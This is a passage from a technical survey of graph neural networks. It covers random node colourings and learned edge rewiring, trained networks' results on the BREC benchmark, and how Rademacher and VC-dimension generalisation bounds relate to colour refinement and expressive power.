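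**Comparison with tuple colouring.** Neither tuple colouring nor random features with a fixed number of colours and draws is stronger than the other. Pair colouring separates all these hard pairs, which such random features cannot do. Conversely, for every tuple size, random features separate some graphs that tuple colouring cannot. To prove this, Nerem and colleagues start with a CFI pair that tuple colouring of the given size cannot separate, and attach a path of new nodes to every original node. Tuple colouring still cannot separate the graphs. But if each node randomly draws one of two colours, the colours along a path form a binary label for the node at its end. For a graph with 1,000 nodes, paths of 22 nodes make all the labels differ with probability at least 5/6. One draw then separates the graphs with probability above two thirds.

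A few colours are also enough for some useful tasks. To detect a path of four different nodes, which exists in the six-cycle but not in the two triangles, the network gives every node one of four colours at random and checks for a path that contains all four. A given path of four different nodes contains all four colours with probability 24/256. With 50 random colourings, the network misses an existing path at most 1% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, whatever the size of the graph.

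Experimental results are consistent with the theorem about colours. Nerem and colleagues took networks trained with continuous random features and rounded each feature to one of two values without retraining. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on EXP, a set of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. On the task of identifying which nodes of a 100-node graph lie on triangles, ROC-AUC fell from 94.0% to 93.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

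### Randomly rewiring the input

"Rewiring" here means deleting or adding edges before the network runs. Unlike a colour-preserving edge swap, it changes the node vectors, so it can help to separate graphs. Deleting any edge from the six-cycle leaves a path of six nodes, and deleting any edge from the two triangles leaves a triangle and a path of three nodes. Two rounds of colour refinement separate the resulting graphs.

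In *Probabilistically Rewired Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Qian, Manolache and colleagues (2023) train one GNN to choose which edges to change and a second to make the prediction from the altered graph. The first GNN scores each candidate edge, and the program samples a fixed number of edges to delete or add, favoring those with high scores. Sampling has no ordinary derivative, so they use an approximate one to train both networks together.

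Learning which edge to delete does not help with the six-cycle and the two triangles, because all their edges are alike and deleting any one of them separates the graphs. It does help if most edges are irrelevant. Suppose each of the two graphs also contains 1,000 separate edges that touch nothing else. Deleting one edge at random from each graph removes a ring edge from at least one of them only about 1.2% of the time. The first GNN scores ring edges differently from the separate ones, so it can learn to delete only ring edges. Qian and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of graphs, the learned choice separates them with a probability as close to 1 as desired, while uniform deletion does so with a probability as close to 0 as desired.

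Random deletion can also make two copies of the same graph look different. If a graph with $m$ edges has no symmetries, uniform deletion may remove the same edge from both copies only once in $m$ attempts. Learned scores can avoid this on almost all graphs by concentrating deletion on one edge that colour refinement can identify, but no scores can do so when colour refinement cannot tell many edges apart.

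In experiments, a GIN with learned rewiring classified EXP perfectly, compared with 51.1% for GIN alone. On CSL, which contains ten kinds of regular graph, it reached 99.8%, while GIN alone reached 10%, the same as guessing. Rewiring requires a second GNN, several samples for each graph, and a list of candidate edges. That list has about $n^2$ entries if the method can add an edge between any two nodes, so Qian and colleagues restrict it, for example to the pairs that are farthest apart. Deleting a fixed number of edges separates no more graphs than marking their endpoints would, so this method cannot separate large enough CFI pairs either.

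### How well do trained networks separate hard pairs?

These theorems describe what some choice of weights can achieve. To test what trained networks achieve, Wang and Zhang built BREC, a set of 400 pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. It has four categories:

- Basic: 60 pairs of small graphs with mixed degrees.
- Regular: 140 pairs, of which 50 are strongly regular and 40 belong to two other highly symmetric families.
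- Extension: 100 pairs that pair colouring can separate.
- CFI: 100 pairs with up to 198 nodes per graph, some of which defeat even triple colouring.

Deciding whether a network separates a pair is harder than it sounds. Rounding errors give slightly different outputs even for two numberings of the same graph, and the true difference between two graphs can be just as small. Earlier work simply counted any difference above a fixed threshold, such as 0.0001. Wang and Zhang use a statistical test instead:

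1. Train a new network on the pair, with a loss that pushes the two representations apart.
2. Make $q$ randomly renumbered copies of each graph, and compute the differences $d_1, \dots, d_q$ between the representations of the two graphs.
3. Compute $T^2 = q\,\bar d^{\top} S^{-1} \bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences and $S$ their covariance matrix. This is large if the mean difference is large compared with the scatter.
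4. Do the same for one of the graphs and renumbered copies of itself.

The pair counts as separated only if $T^2$ is above a threshold in step 3 and below it in step 4. The threshold comes from the distribution that $T^2$ would have if the true mean difference were zero. The check in step 4 also makes the test usable for networks with random outputs. The test trains a new network for every pair, which takes a lot of computation, so *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) stopped after 260 pairs. A plain GIN separated none of them, as the theory predicts.

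Wang and Zhang tested 23 methods, including these:

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSN (pattern counts) | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
| Pair colouring, without training | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGN (pairs of nodes) | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| I²-GNN (many copies) | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| DropGNN (random node deletion) | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 |
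| Graphormer (shortest-path distances) | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |

Among the regular graphs, pair colouring separates only the 50 ordinary pairs and none of the strongly regular ones. Pattern counts separate many of the strongly regular pairs but no CFI pairs, whose differences are spread over the whole graph.

I²-GNN had the best score of any trained network in that study, 70.2%. The highest scores since then come from larger tuples. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, use attention to update the vector of each pair or longer tuple, and Yang uses pairs of edges. With $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, the costs and scores are:

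| Method | Vectors | Steps per layer | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloydNet, pairs of nodes | $n^2$ | $n^3$ | 67.5% |
| Yang, pairs of edges | $m^2$ | $m^3$ | 89.8% |
| FloydNet, triples of nodes | $n^3$ | $n^4$ | 95.0% |
| FloydNet, groups of four nodes | $n^4$ | $n^5$ | 99.8% |

BREC is therefore almost solved, but with more computation than most applications could manage. Its largest graphs have 198 nodes and about 1.5 billion ordered groups of four nodes, and one layer takes about 300 billion steps on a graph of that size. Each version of FloydNet separated exactly the same pairs as the matching colouring procedure, which needs no training.

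Methods that need less computation still score much lower. The transformer with random-walk encodings in *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) reached 58.5%. *Message-passing graph persistence* (Franco, Moura and colleagues, 2026) adds edges one group at a time and records when parts of the graph join and when cycles close. Its best result was 53%, almost the same as that of an older method without message passing. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes each edge by the shortest cycles through it. In 90 of the pairs, every edge of both graphs has the same description, and the method separated none of these pairs.

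Small differences between scores mean little, because results for the same method vary between studies. PPGN separated 23 CFI pairs in Wang and Zhang's test and none in the edge-girth study. Colour refinement with counts of patterns of up to three nodes separated 105 pairs in Wang and Zhang's test, but *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) reports a score of zero for a GIN with triangle counts. The two versions may attach the counts differently. FloydNet, which uses pairs of nodes as PPGN does, separated all 60 CFI pairs that pair colouring can separate, so the use of pairs does not explain PPGN's low score on CFI pairs.

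## How does local permutation invariance enter the generalisation bounds?

A network that can separate two graphs may still give wrong answers about graphs outside its training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error on unseen graphs and its error on the training graphs. Garg and colleagues proved an upper bound on this gap for networks whose aggregation ignores the order of the neighbours. Their proof starts from an equation that also explains why such networks confuse some graphs. A small gap does not help a network tell those graphs apart.

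### Margins and coin tosses

Suppose we draw $m$ training graphs independently from a population of labelled graphs. If the network's weights were fixed before the draw, its training error would be an ordinary sample average, and with 10,000 graphs it would usually lie within one percentage point of the true error. But training chooses weights that suit the sample, so the usual formulas for sample averages no longer apply, as *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) explains. One way round this is to bound the gap between training error and true error for every permitted setting of the weights at once, since training has to end at one of them.

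Garg and colleagues study graphs with two possible labels, 0 and 1. Their network computes a number $f(G)$ between 0 and 1 and predicts label 1 if it is above 0.5. The margin $\tau$ is $2f(G)-1$ if the true label is 1 and $1-2f(G)$ if it is 0, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and close to 1 when it is also confident. The margin loss with threshold $\gamma$ is 1 if $\tau \leq 0$, 0 if $\tau \geq \gamma$, and $1 - \tau/\gamma$ in between. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, an output of 0.6 for a graph with label 1 has a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.6. The proof requires that a small change in the weights has a small effect on the loss. The margin loss satisfies this because it changes gradually, whereas a count of errors would jump when the output crosses 0.5.

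The Rademacher complexity of a class of networks measures how well the class can fit random labels. Toss a coin for each training graph, write $s_j = 1$ for heads and $s_j = -1$ for tails, and look for the network whose outputs agree best with the tosses. The complexity is the average score of the best network over all possible tosses:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sup_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m s_j f(G_j)\Big].$$

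For example, suppose the networks output 1 or −1, and half of the training graphs are six-cycles and the other half pairs of triangles.

| Class of networks | Complexity, 4 graphs | Complexity, 100 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 0 | 0 |
| Any network that gives all the graphs the same answer | 0.375 | 0.080 |
| Any network that gives all six-cycles one answer and all pairs of triangles one answer | 0.5 | 0.112 |
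| Any assignment of answers to individual graphs | 1 | 1 |

The second row covers standard GNNs, which cannot tell the two kinds of graph apart, and the third covers networks that can. A lower value means the class fits random labels less well, which gives a tighter bound on the generalisation gap. The last row is the worst case, where the class can fit any labels, so a low training error is no evidence that a network will do well on new graphs.

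A standard theorem turns the complexity into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training graphs,

$$\text{true error} \;\leq\; \text{training margin loss} + 2\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_\gamma + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_\gamma$ is the complexity of the networks combined with the margin loss. For 10,000 graphs and $\delta = 0.05$ the last term is about 0.04. The rest of the work is to find a limit on $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_\gamma$.

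### From graphs to computation trees

The networks in the analysis update each node by

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \phi\Big(W_1 x_v + W_2\,\rho\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} g\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)}\big)\Big)\Big),$$

with the same weights and the same functions $\phi$, $\rho$ and $g$ in every layer. After the last layer a small classifier $f_c$ gives each node its own number between 0 and 1, and $f(G)$ is the average of these numbers over all nodes.

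A node's number depends only on its computation tree. Let $T_1, T_2, \dots$ be all the possible trees with $L$ levels below the root, and let $w'_i(G)$ be the share of the nodes of $G$ whose tree is $T_i$. Then

$$f(G) = \sum_i w'_i(G)\, f_c(T_i).$$

In decalin's carbon skeleton, two of the ten carbons are junctions, four are near a junction and four are far from one. By equation 5 of the paper, the output is therefore 0.2 times the number for a junction tree, plus 0.4 times the number for a near tree, plus 0.4 times the number for a far tree.

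The next step picks one node at random from each training graph and keeps only that node's tree. For a given set of coin tosses, the complexity on graphs is based on the highest average score that one setting of the weights can reach over all such picks. Choosing new weights after each pick can only raise this average, so the complexity on graphs is at most the average complexity on randomly picked trees (Proposition 6). The number of nodes in a graph therefore drops out of the bound. The step is also wasteful, because a graph with 3,000 nodes counts for no more than one tree.

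Equation 5 also implies that the network cannot tell some graphs apart. The output depends on the graph only through the shares $w'_i(G)$, and bicyclopentyl has the same shares of the same trees as decalin, so the two molecules get the same output whatever the weights. The same dependence lets the proof ignore everything about a graph except its trees.

### Where the order of the neighbours drops out

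The remaining task is to show that the weights cannot do too many different things on a tree. It needs several limits, which Garg and colleagues assume:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r$ | Width, the number of entries in each node's vector |
| $d$ | Largest number of neighbours of any node |
| $L$ | Number of layers |
| $B_x$ | Greatest length of a node's feature vector |
| $B_1$, $B_2$ | Most that $W_1$ and $W_2$ can stretch a vector (their spectral norms) |
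| $B_\beta$ | Greatest length of the weight vector $\beta$ in the classifier $f_c$ |
| $C_\phi$, $C_\rho$, $C_g$ | Most that $\phi$, $\rho$ and $g$ can magnify a difference between two inputs |
| $b$ | Greatest absolute value of any entry that $\phi$ returns |

Take one tree and run it with two settings of the weights, $(W_1, W_2)$ and $(W_1', W_2')$. Let $\Delta_L$ be the distance between the two vectors at the root. Part of the difference comes from the root's own use of the weights, and part comes from below, because the children's vectors have changed too. If no child's vector has moved by more than $\Delta_{L-1}$, then no message has moved by more than $C_g \Delta_{L-1}$, and the sum of at most $d$ messages has moved by at most $d\, C_g \Delta_{L-1}$. It makes no difference which child sent which message. After $\rho$, $W_2$ and $\phi$ the result is

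$$\Delta_L \leq C_\phi B_x \|W_1 - W_1'\| + C_\phi R\, \|W_2 - W_2'\| + C d\,\Delta_{L-1}, \qquad C = C_\phi C_\rho C_g B_2,$$

where $R$ is the greatest possible length of the aggregated vector. Garg and colleagues call $C$ the percolation complexity.

The inequality in Garg and colleagues' bound needs less than permutation invariance. It uses a sum whose terms each have a limited effect. For example, the rule "twice the first neighbour plus the second" depends on the order, but its result moves by at most three times the largest change in a message, so the same recursion works with 3 in place of $d = 2$. Garg and colleagues also note that their analysis extends to messages with different weights. They warn that without invariance the bound would depend on the worst order of the messages, which is right about the setting, since an ordered aggregation needs an order as part of its input.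 Invariance guarantees that the trees need no order on their branches.

Each layer multiplies the difference from below by $Cd$, so the total effect of a change in the weights is proportional to $1 + Cd + (Cd)^2 + \dots + (Cd)^{L-1}$. With four neighbours per node:

| $C$ | $Cd$ | Sum for 5 layers | Sum for 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 | 1,023 |

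The sum stays under a fixed limit when $Cd < 1$, equals the number of layers when $Cd = 1$, and grows exponentially with depth when $Cd > 1$. The vectors cannot grow exponentially if $\phi$ is bounded. For instance, tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so a node's vector is never longer than $b\sqrt{r}$, however deep the network is.

### Covering the weights

The permitted weights form a continuum, but nearby settings give nearly equal outputs on every tree, so a finite list can stand in for all of them. For any precision $\varepsilon$, we choose enough settings that every permitted network is within $\varepsilon$ of some network on the list. The two matrices and the classifier contain $2r^2 + r$ weights. A list with $P$ settings is enough if

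$$\log P = 3r^2 \log\frac{12 B_\beta \max\{Z,\; M\sqrt{r}\,\max\{B_x B_1,\, R B_2\}\}}{\varepsilon},$$

for small enough $\varepsilon$, where $Z$ is the greatest length of the root's vector and $M$ is $C_\phi$ times the sum in the table above.

A finite list of $P$ functions with values between −1 and 1 has a Rademacher complexity of at most $\sqrt{2 \log P / m}$. This is where the bound gets its dependence on $r/\sqrt{m}$: the logarithm of $P$ grows like the number of weights, about $2r^2$, and the square root leaves $r$. Garg and colleagues get a sharper result by combining lists of increasing precision, a technique called Dudley's entropy integral. The margin loss multiplies the complexity by at most $2/\gamma$. Their Proposition 7 is

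$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_\gamma \leq \frac{4}{\gamma m} + \frac{24\, r B_\beta Z}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{3\log Q},$$

$$Q = 24 B_\beta \sqrt{m}\,\max\{Z,\; M\sqrt{r}\,\max\{B_x B_1,\, R B_2\}\},$$

with $Z = C_\phi(B_1 B_x + B_2 R)$ and $R \leq C_\rho C_g\, d\, \min\{b\sqrt{r},\, B_1 B_x M\}$.

Garg and colleagues add that one can set $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the norms of the trained weights instead of choosing them in advance. Strictly, this requires another step, because the class of networks must not depend on the sample. The usual solution is to prove the bound for a list of possible norms at once, which adds a small logarithmic term.

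### Three regimes, and the earlier bound

Without logarithms and constants, the bound takes three forms. The last column uses width 64, degree 4, 10,000 training graphs, 3 layers and $\gamma = 1$.

| Condition | Garg and colleagues' bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $C < 1/d$ | $rd/(\gamma\sqrt{m})$ | 2.6 |
| $C = 1/d$ | $rdL/(\gamma\sqrt{m})$ | 7.7 |
| $C > 1/d$ | $rd\sqrt{rL}/(\gamma\sqrt{m})$ | 35 |

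In the first case $M$ has a fixed limit, so depth hardly matters. In the second, $M$ is proportional to $L$ and affects the bound through the length of the vectors. In the third, $M$ grows exponentially, but the limit $b\sqrt{r}$ on each node's vector applies instead, which accounts for the extra $\sqrt{r}$. The exponential then appears only inside the logarithm, whose square root is proportional to $\sqrt{L}$.

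With $d = 1$, these are the known bounds for recurrent neural networks, since those networks process sequences and a sequence is a tree in which every node has one child.

*The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks* (Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner, 2018) gives the earlier bound. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of graphs that its networks can label in every possible way. It does not depend on which graphs the data contain, whereas the Rademacher complexity is an average over tosses for the actual training set. Jegelka gives the VC dimension as order $p^2H^2n^2$ for $p$ weights, $H$ hidden units and graphs with $n$ nodes. With $H = r$ and $p$ about $r^2$, the limit on the gap is of order $r^3 n/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 79,000 in the example for graphs with 30 nodes.

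The new bound is therefore between 2,000 and 30,000 times smaller, and it no longer depends on the number of nodes. It is still useless in the example, because an error rate cannot exceed 1 and so a limit of 2.6 on the gap excludes nothing. A threshold of $\gamma = 1$ is also the most favourable choice, because it requires complete confidence on every training graph. Reducing the three values to 0.1 would take about 6.6 million, 59 million and 1.3 billion training graphs, respectively.

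The constants weaken the bound further. If $C = 1/8$, so that $Cd = 0.5$, and all the other limits in the proposition are 1, its term $2\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_\gamma$ is about 320, even though this is the favourable regime.

Ayday and colleagues quote the complexity as width times depth times degree, divided by $\sqrt{m}$, and conclude that $m$ has to be much larger than width times depth. Because of the square root, $m$ actually has to be much larger than the square of width times depth times degree. In the example, that square is about 590,000 graphs, while width times depth is only 192.

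### The bound on trained networks

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020) computed the bound, including its constants, for networks of width 128 that they had trained on real data. They also proved their own bound with a different method, PAC-Bayes, which considers random disturbances of the trained weights. Their bound is smaller if the weights can be disturbed more without changing the network's outputs much.

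| Dataset | Largest degree | Message-passing steps | Garg and colleagues' bound | Liao and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 25 | 1 | $1.3 \times 10^5$ | $4.7 \times 10^3$ |
| PROTEINS | 25 | 3 | $2.8 \times 10^{10}$ | $4.0 \times 10^9$ |
| COLLAB (social networks) | 491 | 1 | $1.7 \times 10^9$ | $2.6 \times 10^8$ |
| COLLAB (social networks) | 491 | 3 | $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ |

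The steep growth with depth, despite the $\sqrt{L}$ in the third regime, comes from using $\max(0, a)$ as $\phi$. This function has no upper limit $b$, so the exponential sum multiplies the bound directly. Liao and colleagues consider a limit on $\phi$ impractical for typical networks. They also found $Cd > 1$ on every dataset, so the first two regimes did not occur in their experiments.

Liao and colleagues' bound improves the dependence on width from $r\sqrt{\log r}$ to $\sqrt{r \log r}$. It was smaller than the earlier bound in every setting except a synthetic dataset with low degrees and an eight-layer network. Even at its smallest, it is still thousands of times too large to be informative, as they acknowledge.

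Later work has mostly replaced the largest degree with something smaller. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (2024) has a factor $\|A\|^{l-2}$ where Liao and colleagues have $d^{\,l-2}$. Here $l$ counts the layers including the readout, and $\|A\|$ is the spectral norm of the adjacency matrix, which never exceeds the largest degree. For a star with 100 leaves, the largest degree is 100 and the spectral norm is 10, so with $l = 4$ the factor falls from 10,000 to 100. Recent analyses such as *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still rely mainly on degrees, spectral norms and the size of the weights.

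These bounds all hold for any weights within the given norms that training might return. Vasileiou and colleagues call bounds that cover a whole class of networks inherently pessimistic, because the worst network in the class determines them, and training rarely produces that network. Garg and colleagues conclude from the similarity to the bounds for recurrent networks that the success of GNNs is not surprising. That conclusion is too strong, because a bound above 1 is compatible with any test error and so cannot explain why a network does well. Such bounds are more useful as a guide to which quantities might matter, though even then they only show what a particular proof could not rule out.

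### Networks with port numbers

Garg and colleagues supplied two parts of a bound for networks that number each node's neighbours, though they did not prove the bound itself. The first is the computation tree, which works as before once every edge carries the port numbers at its two ends. The second is a replacement for the plain sum over neighbours, which loses track of which message came through which port. Their Proposition 8 instead uses $\sum_i g(p_i) f(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the message and $p_i$ its port number, and shows that suitable $f$ and $g$ keep all the information.

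The proof reuses the decimal encoding that lets a plain sum identify a multiset, but gives each port its own block of digits. With eight types of message and ten digits per port, type 3 at port 1 and type 5 at port 2 add up to $10^{-3} + 10^{-15}$, while the reverse gives $10^{-5} + 10^{-13}$. The proposition also covers infinitely many types, but this construction fails there because a block of fixed length cannot hold them all, so the digits of different ports overlap. The proposition is still true, because we can number the types 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiply the number at port 1 by $\sqrt{2}$, at port 2 by $\sqrt{3}$, at port 3 by $\sqrt{5}$, and so on through the primes. Different lists of messages then always give different sums.

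Garg and colleagues expect a worse bound for these networks because the port number appears as an exponent in their sum and therefore makes the complexity of the aggregation grow quickly with the degree. This reason is not conclusive, since the version with square roots has no such exponent. A simpler reason is that these networks have more weights. With width 64 and degree 4, the single matrix of a CPNGNN layer has 20,736 entries, compared with 8,192 in $W_1$ and $W_2$ together, and the matrix grows with the degree.

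A bound of this kind also assumes that training graphs and unseen graphs come from the same population, which for these networks consists of graphs together with their port numbers. If the port numbers of the unseen graphs follow a different rule from those of the training graphs, the guarantee no longer applies.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Suppose every six-cycle has label 0, every pair of triangles has label 1, and the two are equally common. A standard GNN gives both graphs the same output, so it predicts the same label for both and is wrong half of the time. More training graphs make no difference to this. They do reduce the gap. The network that fits the training set best predicts whichever label happens to be more common there, and on average it does slightly better than half:

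| Training graphs | Average training error | Error on unseen graphs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.0% | 50% | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 49.6% | 50% | 0.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 49.96% | 50% | 0.04 points |

The gap in the first row is half of the 0.080 in the coin-toss table, because the labels are in effect coin tosses for a network that cannot detect what they depend on. The network's failure shows up in its training error, and a bound on the gap, though correct here and even tight with enough data, guarantees only that the network will do as badly on new graphs as on the training graphs.

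Ayday and colleagues give a guarantee that the error of the trained network is at most the lowest error that any network of the chosen architecture can reach, plus a term for the complexity and a term for the confidence level. More data shrink the last two terms, but the lowest reachable error depends on which graphs the architecture can separate.

We can write down a floor for it. Sort all the graphs in the population into groups, so that two graphs are in the same group if no network of the architecture can separate them. Within a group the network has to predict a single label, so it is wrong on every graph with the other one. Whatever the weights,

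$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \sum_{k} \min\big\{P(G \in k,\ y = 0),\; P(G \in k,\ y = 1)\big\},$$

where the sum runs over the groups $k$, and each term is the probability of the group's rarer label. If decalin makes up 3% of a population and bicyclopentyl 1%, with opposite labels, they contribute 1 percentage point. If decaprismane and dodecahedrane make up half a per cent each, again with opposite labels, they add another half point. If every other group has only one label, no standard GNN can get below an error of 1.5%.

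Part of the error floor may have nothing to do with the architecture, because identical graphs can have different labels, as many in IMDB-M do. The rest comes from the architecture treating different graphs as the same. Zopf's accuracy ceilings for the benchmark datasets come from the same calculation, done on samples.

A GNN that matches colour refinement and has a flexible enough readout can reach the floor if there are finitely many groups. The networks that Garg and colleagues analyse sometimes cannot, because their output is an average over nodes. Suppose a graph made of two separate triangles has label 0, a graph made of two separate four-cliques has label 0, and a graph made of one triangle and one four-clique has label 1. Colour refinement separates all three graphs, so the floor is zero. But the output for the mixed graph is a weighted average of the outputs for the other two. If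 both of those are at most 0.5, as label 0 requires, the average is too, so at least one of the three predictions is wrong.

If the network predicts a number instead of a label, its expected squared error is at least the average variance of the target within the groups of graphs it cannot tell apart. If the target is the number of triangles, and six-cycles and pairs of triangles are equally common, this error is at least 1.

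## Does separating more graphs help or hurt on unseen data?

An architecture that separates more graphs has a lower minimum achievable error, but it can also fit more accidental patterns in the training labels. Which effect is larger depends on the number of training graphs and on whether the extra distinctions are related to the labels.

### A bound from the number of classes

Colour refinement sorts $m$ training graphs into classes, where two graphs share a class if they have the same colour counts. Suppose there are $k$ classes and class $j$ contains $m_j$ graphs. A standard GNN gives every graph in class $j$ the same output $f_j$, which we take to lie between −1 and 1. In the coin-toss game that defines Rademacher complexity, the network's score is therefore $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j f_j Z_j$, where $Z_j$ is the surplus of heads over tails in class $j$. The highest possible score is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j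 |Z_j|$, which the network reaches if it outputs 1 for every class with more heads and −1 for every class with more tails.

The average of $Z_j^2$ is $m_j$, so the average of $|Z_j|$ is at most $\sqrt{m_j}$. Therefore

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{m_j} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}.$$

The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when all classes have the same size.

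For 10,000 training graphs in 100 classes, the bound is 0.1. For 10,000 graphs in 10,000 classes, it is 1, the value for networks that can fit any labels. With a margin threshold of 1 and 95% confidence, the gap between training and unseen error is at most 0.24 in the first case. In the second case, the limit is above 2, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025) proved this bound in *Rademacher Meets Colors*. Their proof works for any architecture and any colouring procedure that limits which graphs the architecture can distinguish. They also showed that the complexity changes little between similar samples. If 50 of 10,000 graphs move from one class to another, the complexity changes by at most 0.01.

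They conclude that greater expressive power worsens generalisation, since a finer colouring produces more classes and so a larger bound. But a larger upper bound does not necessarily mean a larger error, and they left experiments to future work. The number of classes can also be misleading when their sizes differ. If 99 classes contain one graph each and the last contains 9,901, the middle expression in the formula is 0.02, a fifth of $\sqrt{k/m}$.

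### The VC dimension counts the same classes

In *WL meet VC*, Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) proved that, for graphs with at most $n$ nodes and 0/1 features, the VC dimension of GNNs with $L$ layers equals the number of classes into which $L$ rounds of colour refinement sort the graphs. Two graphs in the same class always get the same label, so the VC dimension cannot be larger. It cannot be smaller because a wide enough network can simulate colour refinement and then give each class any label.

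The theorem can also be used to estimate the effect of extra separating power. Among the 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, colour refinement fails to distinguish 312 pairs, so it sorts the graphs into at least 10,805 classes. A network that separated all of them would have a VC dimension at most 2.9% higher. Bounds on the gap usually grow with the square root of the VC dimension, so they would rise by about 1.4%. The increase is small because standard GNNs can already fit almost any labels on this collection.

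The VC dimension has no upper limit if the graphs can be any size. Even two-layer networks of width two can label arbitrarily many graphs in every possible way if their weights are precise enough. Morris and colleagues constructed a family of such networks whose weights need about $b$ bits and whose VC dimension is exactly $b$.

Limiting the width and the number of colours in each graph makes the VC dimension finite again. With $P$ weights, $L$ layers, $\max(0,a)$ as the non-linear function and at most $u$ colours in any one graph, the VC dimension is at most of order $LP\log(uP)$. This bound grows slowly with $u$. For a network with three layers of width 64, raising $u$ from 1 to 100 increases it by less than half.

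*VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) gives bounds for smooth activation functions such as tanh, and also points out a benefit of having more colours in the training set. Graphs with the same colours are copies of one pattern, so more colours give the network more patterns to learn from.

### What happened when networks got deeper and wider

Morris and colleagues trained networks of width 64, with different numbers of layers, on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Each added layer lets the network use one more round of colour refinement.

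| Layers | ENZYMES: classes | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | NCI1: classes | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 40.7 | 33.7 | 2,889 | 74.5 | 67.9 |
| 1 | 595 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 3,906 | 92.0 | 78.6 |
| 2 | 595 | 93.5 | 62.7 | 4,027 | 98.3 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 595 | 98.0 | 58.7 | 4,039 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| 6 | 595 | 99.4 | 54.0 | 4,039 | 99.6 | 83.4 |

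They conclude that these results largely confirm the theory. NCI1 does fit it, since the number of classes and the gap both grow quickly at first and then level off. ENZYMES fits badly, because its number of classes stops growing after one layer while the gap grows from 14 points to 45. On MCF-7, a larger set of molecules, the number of classes rises from 11,533 to more than 27,000, but the gap stays within 0.2 points of zero. Training accuracy there is about 92% at every depth, so the network barely uses the extra distinctions.

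Width had a large effect even though it does not change which graphs colour refinement can separate. For five-layer networks on ENZYMES, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 6 points at width 4 to 45 points at width 1,024. Test accuracy still rose from 25.3% to 54.3%, because training accuracy rose by more than the gap did.

The same happened on NCI1. From zero to three layers, the gap grew from 6.6 to 16.3 points and test accuracy rose by 15.6 points, so a network with a larger gap can still be better.

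### The error floor and the gap in one example

Suppose a population consists of 100 equally common colour classes. In 90 of them, all graphs have the same correct label. Each of the other ten contains two equally common graphs with opposite labels, as decalin and bicyclopentyl might have. A standard GNN is wrong on half the graphs in these ten classes, so its error rate is at least 5%.

One remedy separates only the ten mixed pairs, which makes 110 classes. Another separates those pairs and also separates graphs by an irrelevant detail, which splits each of the 110 classes into ten and makes 1,100. Both remedies lower the floor to zero.

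Now suppose 20% of the training labels are wrong at random. The network predicts the most common training label in each class and guesses if there is a tie or the class has no training graphs. The table gives its approximate error on unseen graphs, measured against the correct labels.

| Training graphs | Standard GNN, 100 classes | Matched remedy, 110 classes | Excessive remedy, 1,100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
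| 100 | 32% | 31% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 3% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 5% | below 0.1% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

With 1,000 training graphs, the standard GNN's error is the 5% floor plus about 2 points from limited training data. The matched remedy removes the floor but adds about one point to the error from limited data. The excessive remedy leaves an average of one training graph or fewer per class, so the network often copies a wrong label or has to guess. It starts to beat the standard GNN somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 training graphs.

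This example treats the classes as unrelated, which makes extra classes look more harmful than they usually are. A real network uses the same weights for every graph, so what it learns from one class affects its predictions for similar ones.

### When extra power widens the margin

*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number of classes with a measure of how far apart graphs with different labels are. It describes each graph by a vector that lists how many nodes have each colour in each round, scaled to length 1. If a flat boundary can separate the two labels, the margin $\lambda$ is the largest possible distance from such a boundary to the nearest vectors on either side. The VC dimension of classifiers with margin $\lambda$ is of order $1/\lambda^2$, however many colours there are.

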